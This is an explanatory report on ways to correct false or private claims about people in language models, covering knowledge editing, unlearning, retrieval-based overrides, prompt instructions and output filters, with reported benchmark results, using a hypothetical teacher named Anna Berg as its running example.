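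The training affected much more than direct answers. The model used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and it kept to most of the implanted claims when a second model argued against them over several turns. The claims it abandoned were mainly ones that contradict basic science. Slocum and colleagues also broke each description into single-sentence facts and tried AlphaEdit on them. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often changing one aspect of a claim without the rest.

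This is the best evidence that engineers can make a model use a new fact consistently. It also suggests that Anna Berg's true reason for leaving would be easy to implant, since it is plausible and contradicts very little in the training text. Anthropic already trains its Claude models on synthetic documents, but to shape their conduct rather than to correct facts about people.

For private facts, however, the method has a serious drawback. The original training text probably never mentioned Anna Berg's illness. The new training set would mention or imply it in tens of thousands of documents, and Xiong and colleagues showed that repetition is one of the main causes of memorization. The company couldn't easily use just a few documents, because Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a key reason why the fact carried over to new contexts. The company would also have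 the documents on its servers, and the model that wrote them would have received her diagnosis.

The chatbot might also bring up her illness unprompted. Slocum and colleagues put a marker at the start of each synthetic document and added the ordinary web pages because, without these precautions, the model mentioned the implanted fact too readily when answering unrelated questions. This is more harmful when the fact is a diagnosis than when it is a baking temperature, because it discloses her illness to people who didn't ask about it. A test right after training might not reveal the whole problem. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025) found that a model may not memorize personal information when it first trains on it, but may memorize it later in training.

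### How well edits score

Researchers usually report three scores. Efficacy is how often the model prefers the new answer when the question uses the same wording as the edit. The paraphrase score is the same measure for reworded questions. Specificity is how often the model still gives the right answer about subjects the edit should not have changed. For an edit about Anna Berg, those subjects would include her colleagues.

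CounterFact, the best-known test, inserts false facts so that the model can't already contain them. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) used it to check Fang and colleagues' results and to try AlphaEdit on newer models.

| Model | Edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity (before editing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% (89.5%) |
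| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,000 | 99.8% | 88.8% | 80.0% (84.0%) |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 2,000 | 48.9% | 50.0% | 49.7% (54.5%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,000 | 45.3% | 48.2% | 55.2% (86.1%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.7% | 49.5% (89.5%) |

The Llama 3 scores after 2,000 edits closely match the original ones. But the edits failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, probably because these models arrange their layers differently from the models for which Fang and colleagues designed the method. And by 5,000 edits Llama 3 did no better than a coin toss between the old answer and the new one. (By 10,000 edits its efficacy had partly recovered, to 69.4%, which Suresh and Hariharan can't fully explain.)

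CounterFact's scoring is lenient because it only compares the probabilities the model gives to two answers. If the edit made "cancer treatment" more probable than "a fraud conviction", but "theft" was more probable than either, the edit would count as a success and the chatbot would call Anna Berg a thief. Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models with excellent scores often wrote incoherent text. They couldn't establish whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

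Liu and colleagues apply a stricter rule, which requires the new answer to be the model's most probable one. After 300 edits, AlphaEdit still reached 97.3% efficacy on Llama 3, with a paraphrase score of 71.5%. After 5,000 edits made one at a time, it scored zero. BetaEdit still had 73.2% efficacy after 10,000 edits, but its specificity fell from 21.8% to 10.2%, meaning the model lost about half of the neighbouring facts it used to get right.

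*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic test. The researchers collected questions that models had answered wrongly, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and used six editing methods to insert the right answers. Then they let the edited models answer freely. On Llama 2, the methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier studies.

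Most of the gap came from how the earlier studies tested the model. They gave it the correct answer word by word and checked each time whether it would have produced the next word. They also cut the model's answer off at the length of the correct one. A chatbot that said Anna Berg left for "cancer treatment after a fraud conviction" would pass such a test, because the answer would be cut off before the accusation.

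The average makes editing look somewhat worse than it is, because two of the six methods rarely worked. ROME corrected 69.1% of the errors in Llama 3, and 57.0% when Yang and colleagues reworded the questions. That is useful for trivia but weak for a criminal accusation, since about four in ten reworded questions would still get a wrong answer. These figures are for a single edit to an unedited model. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success fell to about 10%.

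A company could avoid some of this damage by collecting requests and applying them together to a clean copy of the model, as MEMIT allows. It would then have to keep a list of everyone's true facts for the next round. It would also need a way to correct several errors about the same person, because Liu and colleagues say their method struggles when many edits concern one subject. Bernklau might need many edits, since Copilot linked him to a number of different crimes.

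### Famous subjects and invented details

The standard tests mostly concern public subjects. In a CounterFact example from *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), the edit moves the composer Leonardo Balada's job from Pittsburgh to Paris, and the model must still place the physicist Carlo Rovelli's job in Pittsburgh. In an MQuAKE example from the same paper, the edits make Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the British head of state, and the model must then name the head of state of Santos's country of citizenship. Using public subjects lets researchers check the answers without handling anyone's secrets. The biographical test in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) uses fictional people instead of real ones as the new answers.

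The results may not hold for someone like Anna Berg. A model's training data includes a great deal about Rovelli, so its key for him is probably distinctive. The data includes little or nothing about her, and her key may differ only slightly from those of other women with similar names. In the toy case, that kind of overlap caused a large part of the edit to affect other people. The tests don't measure how often this happens with obscure names.

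The three scores also don't measure what else an edited model starts to say about the person. *MetaKE* (2026) gives an example in which AlphaEdit changed the citizenship of Tapio Kantanen, a Finnish runner, to Bulgarian in Llama 3. Asked to continue a sentence about his passport, the model called it Bulgarian, as the edit required, but then added that he was born in Spain to a Bulgarian mother and was doing a PhD on the genetics of Bulgarian sheep. After the same edit with MEMIT, the model mostly repeated the word "French".

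Meng and colleagues had warned in 2022 that even after a successful edit, a model will guess plausible new facts that are likely to be false. In Anna Berg's case, the guesses might include the type of cancer, the hospital and her chances of recovery. The company would have replaced one false statement about her with a true one and several new false ones about her health.

### Studies that edit personal data

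Several studies from 2025 and 2026 apply model editing to personal data or propose doing so. All of them use it to remove information, and none writes a true private fact about a real person into a model.

In *Leaking LoRa*, Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025) trained OPT, a small open model, on customer-service messages containing 200 common passwords, deliberately long enough for it to memorize them. They could then recover 37 of the passwords by prompting. After an update modelled on ROME, they recovered none, but the model's accuracy at predicting the next word of Wikipedia text fell from 40% to 10%. Further training raised it to only 19%. A gentler update kept accuracy at 32% but left five passwords recoverable.

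A careful edit of 37 passwords would probably do less harm than this result suggests. Marinelli and Eckhoff averaged all the passwords into a single key and value, and they changed a different matrix from the one ROME targets. They also measured accuracy on only a handful of samples.

*Editing as Unlearning* (2025) uses ordinary editing methods but makes the new answer a refusal. In Anna Berg's case, the edit would change the model's weights so that it declines to answer the question about her departure. This would be as fast as other edits and would not store her diagnosis. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) also tests editing as a way to remove information, and warns that the removal may be incomplete or damage unrelated abilities.

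Sun and colleagues see editing as a leading candidate for protecting privacy efficiently, because it adds no computation when the model runs. But their experiments show that someone with the weights from before and after an edit can often work out whose fact changed.

*Private Memorization Editing* (2025) comes closest to what a company would do with real data. It first attacks the model to find email addresses, phone numbers and similar details that it has memorized, then edits the weights to stop the model producing them. The method requires access to the training data, and the paper acknowledges that it can't handle secrets that depend on context and have no fixed format. Unlike a phone number, which is easy to recognise and remove wherever it appears, the reason a teacher left her job can be worded in many ways, and whether it is a secret at all depends on who already knows it.

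## The case for removing information instead of replacing it

Unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a model. It would suit Anna Berg because the company needs only the false statement and, if one exists, the article behind it. The company doesn't need to know why she really left, so she has little reason to send it a hospital letter. Her diagnosis never enters the model's weights, so nobody can extract it from them.

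Removal is also the closest technical match to the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR. Unlike a filter, it addresses the error in the model itself. It can help when nobody can establish the truth. Magnussen and Böhme consider unlearning an incomplete answer to inaccuracy, but accept that cautious operators might prefer to give no information about a person rather than faulty information.

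Removing information can still expose personal data. Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* that comparing a model before and after a deletion can reveal the deleted data, and that deletions can expose people whose data remain.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal, which takes the influence of training data out of a model's weights, from suppression, which makes the model less likely to produce certain content. Suppression can leave the information in the weights. Removal doesn't guarantee what the model will output, because models also generate things that were never in their training data. For example, a model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man might still draw something that looks like him.

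### Retraining without the records

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning by comparison with retraining. Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. A method is exact if it produces every possible model with the same probability as training from scratch on the remaining data. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. One common version requires, for any set S of possible models, that

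Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier with one procedure than with the other.

The obvious exact method is to delete the article about Anna Berg and train the model again. That is far too expensive to do for every complaint, and lawyers dispute whether the GDPR can require it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, made retraining cheaper with a scheme called SISA:

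1. Engineers divide the training data into shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. They train a separate model on each shard, adding the data in slices and saving the model before each new slice.
3. When someone requests a deletion, they go back to the last model saved before that person's record came in and retrain from there. The other shards' models stay as they are.
4. The system combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote.

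With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. For 18 requests on images of house numbers, it was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points, although starting from an already trained model greatly reduced this drop.

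Using more shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion, but leaves each model with less data to learn from. *SoK* (2026) points out that it also means more models to train and maintain. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only when the number of deletion requests is less than three times the number of shards, or fewer than 60 requests in their set-up. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that such schemes are rarely practical for modern language models because they need specialised training pipelines and much more storage.

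*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a newer exact method that replays part of the original training. During training, the system logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and other settings, and saves the model at intervals. To delete a record, it returns to the last save before training first used that record, then repeats the rest of the training with a blank in its place. In a model with 2.8 billion weights, the result matched a separate reference run bit for bit.

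How much training engineers must repeat depends on where the record appeared in the training data. If m copies of a false article are scattered at random through the data, the expected share is about m/(m + 1). That is half the training for a single copy of an article about Anna Berg, and about 95% for 20 copies. The company must also have set up the recording before training began. The recording includes a list of identifiers for the training examples, and Abdullah X warns that keeping an identifier that reveals a person's identity may conflict with deleting their data.

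### Lowering the probability of the false answer

Approximate methods adjust the weights of the existing model. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse to make chosen text less probable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

loss = average of log p

Here p is the probability the model gives to the answer it should forget, such as "after a fraud conviction" in reply to a question about Anna Berg's departure. As p approaches zero, log p falls without limit, so another training step can always lower it further. The procedure keeps changing the weights just as strongly after the model has stopped giving the answer, and the model soon generates gibberish on other subjects too. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse.

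Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), uses a loss that cannot fall below zero:

loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the same answer, and β is a setting that engineers choose. The effect is to multiply each gradient ascent step by

2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This multiplier starts at 1, when p equals p₀. If β is 1, it drops to 0.18 when p has fallen to a tenth of p₀, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. The push therefore fades as the model forgets. With either method, engineers usually add a second term that trains the model on text it should keep.

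Neither formula contains the truth about Anna Berg. Engineers can also apply both to an invented claim, because neither requires the false statement to have been in the training data.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model. The table follows their classification.

| Method | What engineers do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining in full or by shard | Train again without the record | Removal |
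| Gradient ascent, NPO | Lower the probability of the unwanted answer | Suppression |
| RMU | Push the model's internal numbers for the topic in a random direction | Suppression, by scrambling |
| Refusal training | Train the model to reply "I don't know" | Suppression, by refusal |
| Counterfactual training | Train the model on a made-up alternative answer | Overwriting, as in knowledge editing |

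In *Models in the dark*, Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) likewise describe approximate methods as suppressing the influence of data without removing it. One sign of this is that rounding the weights to 4 bits, a common way to reduce the memory a model needs, can bring back answers the model was meant to forget. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that the changes these methods make to the weights are often too small to survive the rounding.

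### How well approximate methods forget

The usual benchmark is TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers train a model on the whole set and then make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They also train a reference model without those authors. A statistical test compares how much probability the two models give to right and wrong answers, and its p-value is the "forget quality". A value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference.

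The better methods do very well by this measure. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), NPO and two related methods scored between 0.919 and 0.999 on all three tasks while keeping the models' general ability fairly stable. RMU preserved general ability about as well but removed information less consistently.

Results are less favourable in *ShadowBench* (2026), which adds questions that approach a subject indirectly, without relying on its name. After NPO, the open model Qwen3-8B reproduced much less of the original answers to direct questions, but it still got 64.9% of the indirect ones right, down from 100%. Some of that drop was probably general damage, because accuracy on control questions also fell, to 75.8%. Llama 3 8B got only 35% of the indirect questions right, but it also got only 36.5% of the control questions right. These results suggest that a question about local teachers convicted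 of fraud might still bring up Anna Berg's name.

*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) tested unlearning methods on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The main model had a general ability score of 0.787 before unlearning. Gradient ascent and two variants kept the score between 0.70 and 0.77, but 62% to 90% of the answers still leaked the facts the model should have forgotten. After R²MU, a method designed for reasoning models, the model's answers leaked nothing, but its score fell below 0.59 and at least 95% of its responses were incoherent.

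A company would also face many requests, and Graßhoff and colleagues report that a model's performance can deteriorate exponentially as the company removes more data. TOFU may make removal look easier than it is, because its facts come from one small, tidy dataset, whereas a false claim about a real person may be spread across many web pages.

### What the model says afterwards

A model trained to forget an answer still generates a reply when a user asks the question. Maccoby and Wang measured what these replies contain after unlearning by gradient ascent. On their largest task, of 400 questions, their rates correspond to 324 answers that still leaked the facts the model was trained to forget. Of the other 76 answers, 72 contained new fabrications, three were incoherent and one amounted to "I don't know."

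The two variants of gradient ascent gave similar results. Even after refusal training, only 74%, 13% and 42% of the non-leaking answers on the three tasks were refusals. With Maccoby and Wang's own method, the model refused every direct question, but the method steers the model while it is answering and leaves its weights unchanged.

Many unlearning tests count a fabrication as a success. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), a model that had forgotten the title of an author's book made up a different one. The paper calls this the desired behaviour, while noting that the new title isn't meant to be correct. Yoon and colleagues accept that retrained models can also hallucinate, and consider this an expected consequence of removing information. Exact unlearning guarantees only that the model will behave as if it had never seen the data.

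That standard is sensible for erasure but poor for correcting a false accusation. If the chatbot no longer mentioned the conviction but said that Anna Berg left after a row over missing money, it would still be defaming her.

A model can also score well on forgetting when it is broken. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), a model answered every question by repeating the word "always" after gradient ascent, but its scores on the forgotten material looked like perfect forgetting. *Confess What You Know* (2026) asked several unlearned models about a fictitious author whom the training data described as part of the LGBTQ+ community. Even the model the paper labels the gold standard produced meaningless repetition. An incomplete version of the paper's method replaced the description with a different, false one, and only the full version expressed uncertainty.

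*LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes a dilemma in which aggressive unlearning damages a model's general ability, while cautious unlearning leaves the model to fill the gap with new fabrications. One remedy is to train the model, as part of the unlearning, to give a fallback such as "I'm not sure." The model would then stop making claims on a single point, which is close to what Anna Berg needs.

However, training a model to refuse some questions can make it refuse others. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) found that most refusal-trained models also gave stock refusals to questions they should have answered. Models treated with NPO answered such questions correctly but then added fabrications. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), standard methods frequently replaced correct details about other authors with generic or invented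 ones. Removing an error about one person can therefore create errors about others. Counterfactual training carries a wider risk because it teaches the model to state falsehoods. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that it substantially raised hallucination rates on unrelated tasks.

### Whether there is a record to remove

Removal works best when the error came from false or outdated text. If a local news site reported a fraud charge against Anna Berg that prosecutors later dropped, retraining without the report removes the model's source for the charge. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey, cites earlier work in which removing erroneous knowledge reduced hallucination.

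But the company has to find every copy of the information. Yoon and colleagues note that a correctly retrained model can still give the old answer if the same information appears elsewhere in the data. OpenAI can search its data for someone's email address, but searching for Anna Berg's would probably miss a news report about her.

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) starts from the error instead. Its method compares several generated answers with trusted evidence, marks the unsupported words, traces them to particular pathways in the model and edits those pathways. For Anna Berg, the evidence could be a certificate showing that she has no criminal record, which contains no information about her health. But according to the paper, an error caused by missing knowledge may call for correction rather than removal.

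An invented claim is the clearest example of a model lacking knowledge. If no training text mentioned a conviction, there is no record of it to delete. Bogen and colleagues explain that removal applies to specific pieces of training data and cannot target the general patterns a model has learned from many of them. The guess about Anna Berg may come from thousands of unrelated stories about people who left their jobs suddenly. Deleting the few pages that mention her could make the model's guesses less accurate, because it would have even less information about her.

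Engineers can suppress an invented claim with gradient ascent or negative preference optimization (NPO). But these methods make one wrong answer less likely without supplying the right one, so the model may give its next most likely answer instead. *Generative Model Unlearning* therefore treats a false association and a tendency to fabricate as separate problems that need different methods.

When a model has merged two people, its training data may contain nothing false. The model that turned the two Senators Grundy into one man, for example, had their dates of service right. Deleting the pages about them would remove correct facts about both men without helping the model tell them apart.

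A model might say that a teacher named Anna Berg was convicted of fraud when the conviction belongs to another woman with the same name. Removing reports of the trial would clear the teacher, but it would also delete accurate information about the other woman. Removing everything under the name would delete accurate information about both. To tell them apart, the model needs more information, such as a middle name or home town, which may also be personal data.

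### The missing true statement

Magnussen and Böhme object that unlearning only deletes or suppresses personal data and doesn't replace it with correct data. Martin Bernklau, for example, would want Copilot to describe him as a court reporter, which unlearning can't guarantee.

Graßhoff and colleagues describe erasure followed by relearning as a way to rectify data in a model. They add that full retraining on revised data is widely considered the most GDPR-compliant way to honour the rights to erasure and rectification. *Generative Model Unlearning* warns that if engineers insert a correction without first suppressing the false association, the old claim may return when a question takes several steps of reasoning.

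This would be a good solution for Bernklau, since the facts the model would relearn are already public. But relearning the true reason Anna Berg left would put her diagnosis in the weights, as knowledge editing does, which would undo the main advantage of removal.

The company could have the model relearn something less private. If the news site had published a notice that prosecutors dropped the charge, engineers could replace the original report with that notice before the next retraining, so that the model could learn a denial that was already public. No such notice would exist for an invented conviction, so the company would have to write the denial itself or train the model to decline the question.

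## The case for correcting answers outside the model

A company can leave the model's weights alone and keep its corrections in an ordinary database. An entry for Anna Berg might read: "The Anna Berg who taught here until 2019 has no criminal conviction. Give no reason for her departure." Staff can read the entry and change it the same day if it is wrong. If she later wants it removed, they can delete the row. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) points out that there is no guarantee a fact trained into the weights can be removed, because how to do so is an open research problem.

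A database can also give different users different information. An assistant for the personnel staff who handled her sick leave could use a fuller record than the public chatbot, whereas an edited model contains the same fact wherever it is used. The records can also be kept when the model is replaced. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) attached one correction system, without retraining it, to several sizes of the same language model, and over 99% of corrections worked on simple questions at every size.

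Leaving the weights alone also avoids damaging the model. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) made 1,000 successive corrections to Llama 3 8B. The model's average score on four general tests fell from 0.61 to 0.23 with AlphaEdit, which changes the weights, but stayed at 0.61 with their own method, LightEdit, which does not.

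Weight edits can make a model worse at using outside evidence. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026), models received a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for each question. The unedited model answered 59% of the questions correctly. After 1,000 edits, it answered 45% correctly with MEMIT and 3% with AlphaEdit. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) also found that contradicting text in the prompt readily suppresses an edited fact. If engineers had edited Anna Berg's record in the weights, a single false web page in the prompt could make the model repeat the accusation.

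### A correction the system looks up

When a user asks a relevant question, a retrieval override finds the stored correction and gives it to the model. *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) describes a simple version.

1. The company writes each correction as a plain sentence and adds it to the store.
2. A user asks why Anna Berg left her post. A search program converts the question into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for the stored sentences, and picks out the closest few.
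3. The language model reads these candidates and chooses the one that bears on the question, or replies that none does.
4. The system puts the chosen sentence in front of the question and tells the model to answer from it. If the model chose none, it answers as usual.

The third step is necessary because "Where did Anna Berg train?" is nearly as similar to her entry as a question about her departure is. He et al. found that similarity scores alone could not distinguish questions about different attributes of the same subject.

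On one set of questions, the method got 79% right with Llama 3.1 when the question used the original wording and 67% when it was reworded. It left 99% of unrelated answers unchanged. It got only 41% right when the model had to work out a consequence of the correction, but that was still far more than any of the ten editing methods it was compared with.

LightEdit uses a small classifier, trained on 1,000 examples, for the third step. It also lowers the probability of the old answer's first word, so the model would be less likely to begin its answer with "fraud". Jung and colleagues' results on Llama 3 show how much the method depends on the classifier.

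| After 1,000 corrections | Right, same wording | Right, reworded | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.5% | 27.0% | 100% |
| AlphaEdit (changes the weights) | 91.4% | 57.3% | 37.9% |
| LightEdit without the classifier | 89.0% | 91.1% | 46.1% |
| LightEdit | 95.4% | 94.8% | 99.7% |

Without the classifier, irrelevant corrections reached the model and changed more than half of the answers they should have left alone.

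Neither test involves two people with the same name. If Anna Berg's entry applies to everyone called Anna Berg, the chatbot will also clear the woman who was convicted of fraud. If it applies only when the question mentions the school, it won't correct the answer when an employer types the more likely question, "Who is Anna Berg?" The chatbot could ask which Anna Berg the user means, or limit its answer to the teacher. Either way, the store must hold details that distinguish her from the other woman, such as her school and town.

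Matching names as strings of letters causes further errors. *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports a similar problem with drug names. Six of 159 edits caused all 139 false matches, because one name was part of another, as "tretinoin" is of "isotretinoin". A search for "anna berg" that ignores word boundaries would likewise match Anna Bergman and Johanna Berg.

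A missed lookup is worse for Anna Berg than a poor match. *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) notes that when retrieval fails, existing systems often fall back on the model's unedited fact. In her case, the chatbot would repeat the accusation.

### Memories with a scope detector

Other systems train a separate component to decide whether a question falls within the scope of a stored correction. SERAC, the system Mitchell and colleagues built, has three parts: a memory of corrections, a scope classifier, and a small second model that answers as if the stored correction were true. The classifier estimates, for each correction, the probability that it applies to the question. If β is the highest of these probabilities, then

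answer = main model(question), if β < 0.5

answer = second model(correction, question), if β ≥ 0.5

Suppose the classifier scores "Why did Anna Berg leave her post?" at 0.9. The second model then answers from her entry. If "Where did Anna Berg train?" scores 0.3, the main model answers it, as it should. But "Which local teachers have committed fraud?" may also score 0.3, and the main model may then name Berg.

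Mitchell and colleagues found that, on difficult factual questions, their classifier missed 14.5% of the questions a correction should have covered and accepted 3.3% of closely related questions the correction shouldn't have covered. On a fact-checking task, it wrongly accepted 29.4% of closely related claims. Their classifiers were small even for 2022, so a current one should do better.

GRACE, from *Aging with GRACE* (2022), works inside the model as it runs. Each entry in its codebook has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the list of internal numbers the model produced for the question it got wrong, and the value is a list that leads to the right answer. When a new question produces numbers within the radius of a key, GRACE substitutes the value. If a later correction lands near an existing key, GRACE widens the radius if the answers match and splits the region between the two if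 they differ.

A small radius keeps a correction from changing answers about other people, but the correction also misses reworded questions. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that after 1,000 corrections, GRACE got 93% of questions right when the wording was the same and 8% when it was different. When He and colleagues widened the radius, they gained little. "Why did Anna Berg leave her post in 2019?" might get the corrected answer, while "What happened to Ms Berg?" would probably still get the answer about a fraud conviction.

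Wang and colleagues' own system, also called WISE, copies one matrix of weights, W, from a late layer and trains the corrections into the copy, W′. A router then chooses between them:

use W′ if ‖a(W′ − W)‖ > ε, otherwise use W

Here a is the vector (list of numbers) that the matrix takes as input for the question, and the double bars denote the length of the resulting vector. The formula measures how much the corrections would change the model's processing of the question. The threshold ε is the smallest change among the questions already corrected. Training pushes the change above ε for corrected questions and below it for unrelated ones.

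Wang and colleagues report that WISE scored 72% on reworded questions after 1,000 corrections and left unrelated answers intact. He and colleagues, who let the model write its answers freely, measured only 24% on the same dataset and found that the router sent about 30% of tokens to the right matrix. Singh, however, found that WISE beat every comparable system on one Qwen model. Regardless of these scores, WISE would mix Anna Berg's correction with others in a matrix of weights, so the company could no longer delete it by removing a row.

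Singh also argues that the usual benchmarks can't show whether a detector declines to apply a correction when it should. In a sample of 1,689 questions from three of them, every question concerned a corrected fact, so none required the detector to decline. Singh's own system, INLAY, wrongly applied corrections in 97% of cases in one test. Checking that the question concerned the same relation, as well as the same subject, reduced this to 67%. Requiring higher confidence didn't help in another test, because the detector was already more than 97% confident in its wrong matches.

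Applying a correction to unrelated questions does particular harm when the correction is a denial. If a parent asks where Anna Berg trained and the answer says she has no fraud conviction, the parent learns of an accusation that the original model might never have mentioned in reply to that question.

### An instruction in the prompt

Chatbot developers usually place the same text before every conversation, and they could add a line about Anna Berg to it. The model's input would then include her correction whatever the user asked, even the question about local teachers, without relying on a lookup that could miss it. This could work for a dozen people. With thousands, every conversation would include everyone's corrections, and the irrelevant ones could disrupt other answers, as they did when LightEdit ran without its classifier.

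A general instruction avoids naming anyone. Magnussen and Böhme suggest prompting a model to check for personal data and to decline if it is uncertain, though they add that this wouldn't ensure accuracy by itself. For outdated facts, adding a date may be enough. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where a model had learned both an old fact and its replacement but gave the old one. Putting a date before the question led the model to give the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. This could help Anna Berg if the training text included both the report of a charge and a later notice that prosecutors had dropped it, but it wouldn't correct an invented conviction.

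### Whether models follow the correction

Text added to a model's prompt corrects the answer only if the model uses it instead of what it learned in training. Recent models nearly always do. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one contradicting sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

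The models followed the new sentence less often when they had already given their own answer. In that case, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. A company should therefore supply the correction before the chatbot first answers a question about Anna Berg, not only when a user challenges the answer.

Facts about popular subjects were harder to override. In the same two-turn test, Llama 4 Maverick followed the contradicting sentence for 84.6% of obscure subjects but only 53.8% of popular ones. A correction is therefore more likely to work for Anna Berg, about whom a model has learned little or nothing. It might work less often for Martin Bernklau, because his name appears in many reports of the crimes that Copilot attributed to him.

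The wording of the request mattered most. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the supplied sentence only 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. A user who adds "answer from memory" could therefore undo a correction by accident. The wording of the correction can matter too. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's choice between supplied and learned facts varied with how firmly the supplied text was worded.

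These results have two limits when applied to personal corrections. The sentences supplied in Jeripity Venkata's test were false, so a model that accepts them will also accept a false accusation from a web page. Each sentence also gave the model a new answer to use, whereas a denial only rules out an existing answer.

### A filter on the finished answer

An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it, so it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. The simplest kind searches for a name, such as "Anna Berg", and withholds any answer that contains it or substitutes a stock reply. The company needs to store only her name, but the filter also blocks answers about her years of teaching and about anyone who shares her name. It misses answers that call her only "Ms Berg".

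A filter on claims is narrower because it looks for Anna Berg's name together with an allegation of fraud, either by matching words or by having a second model check what the draft asserts. Matching words would also block "Anna Berg was never convicted of fraud" and accurate reports about her convicted namesake. A second model could tell an accusation from a denial, but it would still need details about both women to tell one from the other.

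Filters work best as a second check, since a claim filter can still catch an accusation in the model's draft if the lookup missed the user's question. The company could then run the lookup again on the draft, which names the person even if the question did not. For example, the question "Which local teachers have committed fraud?" would not retrieve Anna Berg's entry, but a draft answer that lists her would.

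### Correcting the page behind the answer

If a false statement comes from a web page that the chatbot fetched, the correction should be made on that page. Magnussen and Böhme distinguish failures of the model from failures of the whole system, because a model that accurately repeats a false page has worked correctly.

Anna Berg could ask the local news site to add that prosecutors dropped the charge. Any chatbot that fetches the updated page can then report the outcome, whichever company runs it, and she doesn't have to disclose why she left or appear in anyone's list of corrections. If the site refuses, she can ask a search engine to delist the page, so that it no longer appears in results for her name. A chatbot that relies on that search engine is then less likely to find the page, though it may still find it by searching for the school or the charge.

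Old copies elsewhere can defeat both remedies. The unedited model's 59% accuracy in the test with competing documents illustrates this risk, although that test was deliberately harsh because every question retrieved a misleading page. The operator can help by excluding pages it knows to be false from the chatbot's searches. If the model invented the conviction, there is no page to fix, and a new page denying it would publicise the accusation.

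### What OpenAI offers

On its current pages, OpenAI mostly promises to stop a statement from appearing. According to *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people covered by laws such as the GDPR may be able to have personal information kept out of ChatGPT's responses if it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. They apply through a form called "Remove my personal data from ChatGPT responses". The page describes this as an erasure, right to be forgotten or objection request, which makes it a request to withdraw information.

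The company's privacy policy for users outside Europe is broader. According to ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, the policy lets people who find factually inaccurate information about themselves in ChatGPT's output request "a correction or removal". The clause leaves open which they will get. Removing only the fraud claim would be enough for Anna Berg, but Bernklau would need the correction.

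Published statistics on these requests are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, of which the company completed 739,248 at least in part. The total doesn't separate requests about false answers from requests by users who wanted their own data deleted.

### The error that stays in the weights

The main objection to all these designs is that they hide the error without removing it. Graßhoff and colleagues note that such measures neither rectify nor erase data in the model and that people have repeatedly found ways around them. They see little role for these measures in meeting GDPR requests, except as emergency measures when everything else would be disproportionate. Magnussen and Böhme likewise call output filters a temporary patch.

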